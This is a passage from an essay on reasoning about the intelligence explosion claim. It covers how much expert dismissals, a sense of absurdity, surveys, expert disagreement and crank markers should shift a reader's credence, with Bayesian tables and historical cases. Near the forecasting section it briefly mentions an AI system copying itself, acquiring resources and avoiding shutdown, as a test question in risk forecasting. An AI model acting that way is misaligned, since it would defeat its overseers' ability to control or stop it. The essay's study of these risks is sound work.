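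Sumpter also advised Häggström to talk to researchers at a machine learning conference, saying that computer science was suffering from a lack of progress and a "high level of charlatanism". He offered this as an empirical observation, but it looks wrong in hindsight. A year earlier, a neural network called AlexNet had won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, using methods that today's AI systems build on.

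A reader in 2013 could still have learned something from him. He was an experienced modeller who had looked at several texts and found too little data in them to support their theories. His finding was useful evidence about those texts, though he admitted that he had not read the whole literature. It was much weaker evidence about the future of AI.

### Why a harder task can be almost as probable

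Häggström at first thought Sumpter was giving a reason for a very low credence. Sumpter had listed more modest predictions that he considered more probable, such as a person-sized robot that could walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over. Häggström read this as a three-step argument.

1. An intelligence explosion is many times harder to achieve than the robot.
2. It is therefore many times less probable.
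3. It is therefore very improbable.

He rejected the second step using his own record in the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had entered 16 times and always finished. He put his chance of finishing the next one at 0.97, and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995. The whole race is 42 times as long as that first stretch, but he thought he was only slightly less likely to complete it.

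If his chance of completing each 500-metre stretch were an independent 99.5 per cent, he would finish only about 81 per cent of the time. His real chance is higher because the fitness that gets him through the first stretch also gets him through most of the others.

One reader objected that a half marathon is longer than 500 metres but not more complex, since the runner just repeats the same task. The reader preferred the example of rockets. The Moon rocket was much harder to build than the first liquid-fuelled ones, yet engineers progressed to it step by step. The reader added that nobody in 1919 could have known whether a Moon landing fifty years later was very likely or very unlikely. Rockets are a closer comparison with AI because each step required something new.

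Sumpter replied that he had no tested model of an intelligence explosion and had not meant to call one very unlikely. He could predict Häggström's race because he had a model of running that many people had tested over many distances. He could also predict how long next year's robots would stay upright by looking at earlier ones, but he could not use that model to predict whether a robot would one day be completely autonomous.

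Häggström's reading was natural, since Sumpter's chariot story depends on a very low probability. But Sumpter's clarification removed the reason for assigning one. Anyone who had lowered their credence in an explosion because a mathematician seemed to think it very unlikely should have raised it again after reading Sumpter's comments.

### What a bare dismissal is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a surprising claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, then hears an expert call it lunatic without giving a reason. True claims of this kind often sound lunatic too, so the reader estimates that experts would react this way to 60 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. The reaction is therefore two thirds as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This lowers the odds from 1:9 to 2:27, and the probability only to about 7 per cent.

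A specific refutation identifies a premise and gives evidence that it is false. Suppose critics find a convincing refutation for 5 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then one tenth, so a convincing refutation lowers a credence of about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

These figures are illustrative, and so are the others in the table. Each row starts again from 10 per cent.

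| What the reader learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert calls it lunatic | 60% | 90% | 7% |
| An expert who dismisses every such claim calls it lunatic | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| An expert who seldom dismisses anything calls it lunatic | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| The first expert, unusually, does not call it lunatic | 40% | 10% | 31% |
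| Critics find a specific refutation | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Critics look for a refutation and find none | 95% | 50% | 17% |

A dismissal is the strongest evidence when it comes from someone who dismisses few claims and is usually right about those. If someone who dismisses most claims takes one seriously, that can be much stronger evidence than another dismissal from them. The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting credence. A reader who began at 50 per cent would end at 40 per cent after the first expert's remark and at 9 per cent after the refutation.

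People sometimes make convincing arguments against true claims. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Lord Kelvin, the leading physicist of his day, who used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, and the geologists who thought the Earth was much older were right.

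Many critics of the intelligence explosion claim combine scorn with reasons. On his website, Luke Muehlhauser quotes Robin Hanson comparing one version of it to a "super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius builds a machine that takes over the world. Hanson then argues, among other things, that in sixty years of AI research a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance. Readers can test that argument by looking for counterexamples. Once they have weighed it, the joke is no reason to lower their credence further.

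One sign that a reason is specific is that later events can weaken it. Newport argued in his essay that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than simple demonstrations. That claim became much harder to defend once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code. The same change didn't weaken his comparison with the Tyrannosaurus, which never depended on what AI could do.

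Foolish critics turn up whether a claim is true or false, so their objections are not evidence for it, though believers may be tempted to treat them that way. The AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible, asked whether receiving only insults and foolish replies would confirm his view or merely show what kind of person argues online. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes this question, then answers his essay point by point.

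### Black holes at CERN

In 2017 someone asked Devdatt Dubhashi on Facebook whether he and Lappin had considered that superintelligence might be fairly improbable but still likely enough to matter given the stakes. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that they also ignored the "non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN and destroying the world". Some people had feared this before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened its Large Hadron Collider.

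Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, whereas those who dismissed an AI catastrophe had only a hunch. He was referring to *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), which argues roughly as follows.

1. If the collider made any black holes, they would be microscopic, and well-supported theory predicts that they would evaporate almost instantly.
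2. Suppose the theory is wrong and they are stable. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, so they would have been making the same black holes throughout its history. Any with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, which is still here.
3. Suppose they are also electrically neutral, which no concrete theory predicts. Those made by cosmic rays could then fly straight through the Earth, while some made by the collider might stay. The Earth's survival would no longer show that the collider is safe.
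4. Even then, they might grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If they grew faster, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old.

Ord and his co-authors admire this structure, because each step still protects the Earth if the one before it fails. But they point out that a safety argument only gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

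P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

An earlier collider in the United States had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which relied partly on the Earth having survived so far. If the Earth had not survived, nobody would be around to notice, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole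 disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater than that.

The same formula works for a refutation of the explosion claim. If a critic published an apparent proof that an explosion is impossible, a reader might think there was a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in it. A reader who would otherwise put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent should then lower it to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

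Häggström was right that Dubhashi had nothing like the physicists' argument about black holes. Skeptics now have more to cite. Thorstad mentions an expert panel that was hostile to the singularity hypothesis, but his own detailed objections are a better reason for doubt. Even these aren't like the physicists' argument, because several of them would delay an intelligence explosion without ruling it out.

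The Facebook discussion then turned to whether people must calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before calling something else more pressing. They do not have to, since nobody has the time. But someone who has not looked into a scenario should say so rather than describe it as refuted.

### Moonshine, drifting continents, N-rays and polywater

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His reason was that physicists were splitting nuclei by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

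The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round this. If an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, the reaction would keep itself going without the beam. Szilard did not know of a suitable element, and the first ones he considered did not work. Then, at the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Rutherford had been right about particle beams, but he had extended his conclusion to every other method.

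Alfred Wegener's critics made a similar mistake. In 1912 Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had drifted apart, citing matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. Jeffreys was right about those forces, but in the 1960s evidence from the sea floor convinced most geologists that the continents do move, together with the floor around them. A critic who shows that present language models cannot sustain a loop of self-improvement has likewise ruled out one route to an intelligence explosion, but someone may still find another.

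Other bold claims deserved to be doubted. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which seemed to make a faint light slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists reported the effect, but others could not find it. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism essential to the experiment. The observers went on reporting the same results.

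In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin and his colleagues described a thick, stable form of water that they had collected in very narrow tubes. Laboratories in several countries studied this "polywater", but its properties came from impurities, as Deryagin conceded in 1973. According to a well-known story, Richard Feynman had rejected the claim almost immediately. He argued that if ordinary water could turn into something more stable, some animal would live on the energy released instead of food. He rejected the claim quickly, but he gave a reason that others could check.

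These four stories can't show how often dismissed claims turn out to be true, because people remember such stories selectively. They remember scientists who were ridiculed and later proved right, but forget the thousands of ideas that experts correctly rejected at once. N-rays and polywater were wrong and are still famous, but only because scientists at respected laboratories believed in them for a while.

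Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 claims and 20 of them are true. If popular books describe 15 of the true claims and 5 of the 980 false ones, readers will see the experts proved wrong in three stories out of four, even though they were wrong about only 2 per cent of the claims they dismissed. To estimate the true rate, a historian would have to list everything that experts dismissed in a given period, such as all the papers one journal rejected, and check how each one turned out.

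### When a sense of absurdity carries information

People often dismiss a claim only because it feels absurd. LessWrong's *Absurdity heuristic* describes this as a mental shortcut that treats highly unusual situations as impossible. The shortcut is usually helpful, since most stories about objects that fall upwards are false.

Yudkowsky describes three situations in which a claim's apparent absurdity misleads people. They may know a law that should override their first impression, as with a helium balloon, which rises although most objects fall. They may ignore indirect evidence because its conclusion sounds silly. Or they may apply their sense of what is normal to a time when normal life will have changed. He cites the inventor Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for claiming that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers achieved in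 1915.

Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by relying on their sense of absurdity. But he supports this with examples of absurd-sounding things that happened. A fair test would also include absurd-sounding predictions that never came true.

Nobody can entirely avoid dismissing claims because they seem absurd. The blogger Scott Alexander had mocked Saudi Arabia's plan for an extremely long skyscraper, and in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* he considered whether he owed his readers an argument. He could have calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that would assume that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, and defending this assumption would require others. Every argument eventually rests on a premise whose denial seems too absurd to discuss. Alexander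 thinks it is fine to stop at a premise the audience already accepts, but not when people seriously disagree about the point that one side finds absurd. He recommends that people check their sense of absurdity by recording predictions. If a third of the things they call 1 per cent likely happen, they are dismissing ideas too readily.

The philosopher David Lewis faced this kind of reaction for much of his career. He held that every possible world is as real as our own, including worlds with talking donkeys. He complained that many people answered with an "incredulous stare" and few with an argument. He thought he could meet the arguments he did receive, but admitted that he had no answer to the stare. He accepted that disagreement with common sense counts against a theory, but claimed that the benefits of his outweighed this disadvantage. People develop common sense by dealing with one world,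 so they would presumably find the others just as incredible if they existed.

The fact that a claim seems absurd is evidence against it only if it would have seemed less absurd had it been true. This is most likely when the person judging it has judged many similar claims and later found out which were right, as an experienced patent examiner has with perpetual motion machines. No one has been able to check their judgments about intelligence explosions in this way.

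An intelligence explosion sounds absurd partly because it resembles science fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls runaway AI a "persistent trope of science fiction". Writers would have told such stories whether or not an explosion was possible, so the resemblance hardly changes its probability. But the stories could also explain why so many people find the idea believable, which makes their belief weaker evidence.

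An intelligence explosion also seems absurd because growth in the real world nearly always runs into limits. That is a good reason for doubt, but a reader whose initial probability estimate already reflects it should not count it again.

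## How to weigh experts who disagree

A single expert's dismissal or endorsement should change a reader's estimate only a little. But many people have given opinions about AI self-improvement, and each side includes well-qualified people. A reader who can't run the experiments or check the mathematics has to decide how much weight to give each opinion and what to conclude if the experts stay divided.

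### Who counts as an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert on a subject as someone who knows many more truths about it than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. He grants that people also use the word loosely for anyone who knows the evidence and the leading researchers' opinions thoroughly, even if their own answer is wrong. There are plenty of experts on the explosion claim in the loose sense, but there may be none in the strict sense, because nobody has yet seen which answers are true.

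Parts of the claim do have experts in the strict sense.

| Question | Who knows most | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which research tasks can AI do now? | Machine learning researchers, especially at the leading companies | How quickly research runs out of easy discoveries |
| Do ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds researchers? | Economists who study growth | What the newest AI systems can do |
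| How often do forecasts of sudden change come true? | Forecasters with tested records | How AI research works from the inside |

Geoffrey Hinton won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He is an authority on how AI systems learn, but that work gave him no special knowledge of diminishing returns in research. So a reader learns more by asking experts about the parts of the question they know than by asking them all whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

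### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts without becoming one. He lists five things the novice can look at:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, as shown by degrees and posts, for example
4. their interests and biases
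5. their track records

A novice usually can't check an argument's technical premises. But if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a skilled debater can give this impression without knowing more. By this test, Thorstad deserves more attention than Huang or Altman. Thorstad works through the argument for an intelligence explosion and says where he thinks it fails, while Huang called such talk made up and Altman announced that the singularity had arrived.

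*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing the issue oneself from assessing the people who testify about it, and calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice. That is true of assessing Whitfill and Wu's statistics, but less true of judging simpler points, such as whether a speed-up at one company proves that later speed-ups will be larger.

Credentials help exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but they seldom help in choosing between a leading believer in an intelligence explosion and a leading sceptic. Universities award degrees for mastering a field's methods, and no field has a proven method for predicting an intelligence explosion.

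Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Some claims about AI will become easy to check in the same way. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The public will be able to judge that by the end of 2027. But nobody has a track record on intelligence explosions, and accuracy about next year's test scores has so far been little help in judging who is right in the long run.

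### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often reach judgements they can't fully explain. An AI researcher with a strong feeling that progress is about to speed up sharply may have noticed something real.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared studies of many professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers did much worse. He attributed the difference largely to how much repetition and feedback their tasks offered.

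Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in 2009, although they had started from opposite sides. Klein had studied firefighters whose snap judgements saved lives, and Kahneman had spent decades documenting experts' mistakes. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

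An AI researcher who has trained hundreds of models can develop reliable intuitions about whether a small change will help, because each guess is tested within days. No researcher has had that kind of practice with intelligence explosions, so an expert's intuition about one adds little to the reasons the expert can state.

### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked some of them how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

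*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 299 of whom rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be correct. Nine per cent chose "quite likely" (81 to 100 per cent), 20 per cent chose the next category (61 to 80 per cent), and the other 71 per cent gave the argument a 60 per cent chance or less. These ratings don't measure how likely the researchers thought an explosion was. A researcher could accept the argument but doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research, or expect superhuman AI without such a large effect on the rest of technology.

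Experts were already split in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

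The overall median of 75 per cent depends on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. People who attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90 per cent, while the most-cited AI authors gave a median of 50 per cent. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, partly because 65 per cent of them replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom reported the groups separately, so readers can see the difference, but a newspaper that quoted only the overall median would hide it.

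AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many researchers do not have a firm opinion about either.

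The group invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 answers. It believes staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since they now publish less at the conferences where it found researchers' names. The answers also predate the developments of 2025 and 2026, including METR's measurement at Anthropic.

A small poll from October 2026 is more recent but harder to interpret. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent of 103 researchers said recursive self-improvement already existed, while 2.9 per cent said it never would. The poll described a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Some who said it existed may have been thinking of coding assistants, and others of something close to Good's machine.

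### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind such answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

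Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many said it would make every other danger arrive sooner. But 16 of the 25 also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. They may have thought explosive growth was improbable but still worth taking seriously. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

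Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. One doctoral student argued that language models could not produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

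Company researchers may know more. A former company researcher said that insiders remembered what AI could do two and four years earlier, and which objections had since proved false. That experience is useful for judging the pace of progress, but less useful for predicting whether AI's own contribution will keep growing, because human researchers did most of the work in those years.

Twenty of the 25 participants agreed, but this does not mean that 80 per cent of AI researchers do. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, some through a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field and colleagues say they make no claim about a consensus.

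### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has better-known authors. The 22 include Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They claim that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible, but they don't give a probability. They also claim that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years and that governments should urgently prepare.

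In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a news report of 28 September, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the paper by Chan and colleagues, self-improving models "will create" an explosion. Further down, he added that Chan and colleagues consider one far from certain. Anyone who read only the first part would think they had made a much stronger claim than they did.

Their most specific argument uses the growth equation and estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put the ratio λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The argument assumes that AI does all the research, that the ratio stays the same and that nothing else holds progress back.

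1. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The central estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead of speeding up. The value of λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some would duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues suggest this may be because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some of its effects were attributed to research. If λ were 1 and the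 ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, so the timing depends only modestly on λ.

Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the self-improvement loop, and only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate. They have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would limit it. They say nobody has yet worked out a precise test for when an explosion has begun.

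The signatures show that 22 informed people found the paper's argument worth taking seriously, which is a good reason to read it. But a reader who has already weighed its evidence should not raise their credence again for each signature.

### Ten opinions or one

When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so an expert picked at random is no more reliable on that question than a coin flip. One side may still have much better evidence, so the probability need not be 50 per cent. But an even split suggests that the evidence everyone shares is not decisive, which is a reason to distrust probabilities very close to 0 or 100 per cent. Part of the split may also come from the wording, since AI Impacts asked about technology in general and Chan and colleagues wrote about AI.

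Counting experts can mislead even when nearly all of them agree. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 per cent chance and then hears ten experts endorse it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the experts judged independently, the combined ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, and the reader's estimate rises above 99 per cent. But if they all repeat the same source, the combined ratio is still 2, and the estimate rises only to 18 per cent.

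For two experts X and Y who both believe a claim H, Goldman writes the combined ratio as

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to disagree when X is wrong. That might be the case if, for example, Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for errors in X's reasoning.

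The table shows how much the arrangement matters. Each supporter has a ratio of 2, each opponent has a ratio of one half, and the reader always starts at 10 per cent.

| Experts | Combined ratio | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten supporters, all independent | 1,024 | 99% |
| Ten supporters, each after the first adding a ratio of only 1.1 | 4.7 | 34% |
| Ten supporters repeating one source | 2 | 18% |
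| Six supporters and four opponents, all independent | 4 | 31% |
| Six supporters repeating one source, four independent opponents | 1/8 | 1% |

In the last row the majority supports the claim, yet the reader should become less confident in it.

Coady says in *When experts disagree* that opinions which depend on one another can sometimes add evidence. For example, if a hundred good doctors send their own families to the same heart specialist, a patient learns something about the specialist, even though none of the doctors has examined the patient. People's trust in an expert can be evidence that the expert is reliable if they chose the expert carefully.

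Opinions about AI self-improvement depend on one another a great deal. Many believers rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Chan and colleagues extend that trend to mid-2028, several of the interviewed researchers cited it, and the blogger Scott Alexander uses it for his own dates. Chan and colleagues also cite the estimates of λ and β, the study of computing bottlenecks and the calculation of the loop's strength, all of which Whitfill helped to write. Much of the sceptics' evidence that ideas in chips, crops and medicines become harder to find also comes from a single source, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues.

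Some researchers deliberately make experts' opinions less independent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who rated the risks of AI anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. The revised ratings may be better informed, but a reader should treat them as more like one careful group judgement than 272 separate ones.

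### Interests and selection

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. In it, 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded researchers need not have lied, since a company can choose which drugs to study and which results to publish.

AI companies have an obvious interest in the explosion claim, because their valuations depend on what investors expect future systems to do. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said this encourages the companies to exaggerate. But Pachocki and Clark signed a paper asking governments to consider compulsory reporting and limits on automated research, which could cost their employers money. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, although large companies sometimes welcome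 rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Some people make sacrifices to speak out. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence. Giving up such a job is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be mistaken.

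Sceptics have interests as well. Huang's company sells AI chips and could lose sales if fear of runaway AI led governments to restrict development. One academic told Field and colleagues that peers who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics feared for their funding. If so, some academics who take the idea seriously keep quiet, and academics as a group look more sceptical in public than they are.

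Believers can become a majority of specialists through self-selection, even if nobody is biased or has learned anything. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers believe that an intelligence explosion is coming. Half of the believers work on the subject because they think it is so important, but only 5 per cent of the doubters do. A survey of the resulting 50 believers and 45 doubters would find a majority for a view that only a tenth of the original group held. Several of the company researchers interviewed described a similar pattern, with firm believers leaving universities to join the companies.

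A reader can partly correct for this by looking for people who changed their minds after studying the question, and asking why they did. This is harder when every expert may have a bias or an interest, which Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, suspects is the usual case. Even then, opposed interests can be useful. If Anthropic publishes a figure that its competitors and critics would gain by refuting, and they have the data to do so, their failure to refute it is evidence that the figure is right. The redactions in METR's assessment make this check much weaker.

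### Whether to move towards the other side

Philosophers also disagree about what experts themselves should do when equally able colleagues reach a different conclusion. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should clearly become less confident.

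Christensen and Adam Elga think the same holds for harder questions. A person who knows that someone else is equally well informed and careful has no good reason to assume that the other person made the mistake. On this view, called conciliationism, both should move their opinions towards each other's, perhaps all the way to the middle.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference gives good and bad reasoning the same weight. If one person has read the evidence correctly and the other has not, the first has better support for their view and need not move halfway. But it is hard to know when to hold firm, because the person who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure that they read it correctly.

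Few people who disagree about AI are equals in the required sense. A company researcher has seen unreleased models and an economist has studied a dozen other industries, so they would often do better to exchange evidence than to average their conclusions. Someone is most reasonable in holding firm when they can point to a specific error, such as El Louadi's reliance on a test with scores capped at 100 per cent. A lay reader who has found no such error has little reason to side completely with either expert.

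Alexander shifts his forecast partway towards the views of people who disagree with him. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He leaves a 25 per cent chance that this will happen only after 2045, if at all, partly because some smart people think it possible. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and thinks nobody else knows it either.

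### What happened when opponents worked together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed mainly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group were AI specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They spent several weeks exchanging arguments and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. An intelligence explosion is one way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so their estimates bear only indirectly on the explosion claim.

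Neither group moved far. At the end, the median estimate was 20 per cent among the concerned and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Raising the sceptics' median to 20 per cent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

One of the best questions they found was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The two groups' longer-term forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned 40 per cent, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, counting outcomes less extreme than extinction. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The groups also disagreed about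 which side had the burden of proof. Many sceptics thought a catastrophe this century was an extraordinary claim, while the concerned thought that machines more capable than people would be so new that the lack of past catastrophes was little reassurance.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have been straightforward either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. Multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root, which treats a tenfold difference in odds the same way at any level, gives a probability of about 1.7 per cent. If a policy is worthwhile only when the probability is above 5 per cent, a government would adopt it using the first average and reject it using the second.

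The lack of movement doesn't prove that the participants were stubborn, since people who already know an argument learn little by hearing it again. A conciliationist would still say that each group should have shifted its view when thoughtful opponents heard its best arguments and remained unconvinced.

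## Whether a theory can look cranky and be true

Academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots to their colleagues, one of them told interviewers in 2025. For much of the idea's history, its best-known advocates worked outside universities and published on their own websites, so many readers first met it in a form that looked like a crank's theory. Readers who can't check the argument have to decide how much weight to give that appearance.

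A crank is someone who holds an unorthodox theory regardless of criticism. Strangers seldom see this directly, so they judge by outward signs, and crankiness means those signs. Someone can show many of them and still listen to criticism.

### The classic descriptions

The science writer Martin Gardner gave the best-known description of a crank in *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* (1957), and *Gardner on Pseudo-scientists* (2010) reprints much of the book's opening chapter. The first mark he lists is isolation. Recognised journals reject the crank's work, usually for excellent reasons, so he speaks to societies he founded and writes for journals he edits. The second is a tendency towards paranoia, which shows in five ways: the crank considers himself a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads, believes he is persecuted, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established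 theories, and often writes in jargon he invented.

*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, turns such marks into a points system for new theories of physics. It gives 1 point for every statement widely agreed to be false, 3 for every logical inconsistency, 10 for every new term without a proper definition, 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without making any concrete testable predictions. One comparison with Galileo therefore scores as much as forty false statements. This weighting is sensible for identifying cranks, but it would be an odd way to find out whether a theory is true.

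Gardner and Baez mostly had outsiders in mind. The chemist Irving Langmuir was more interested in trained scientists who honestly deceived themselves, such as those who saw N-rays. Langmuir (1953), in *Colloquium on Pathological Science*, listed six symptoms:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause makes little difference.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
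3. The discoverers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that are contrary to experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics rises to somewhere near 50 per cent, then gradually falls until people forget the subject.

The first symptom suggests a test of the acceleration claim. If teams that barely use AI speed up as much as teams that use it all day, AI is probably not the cause. The sixth symptom is useless while a dispute is going on, because a true theory also gains supporters at first.

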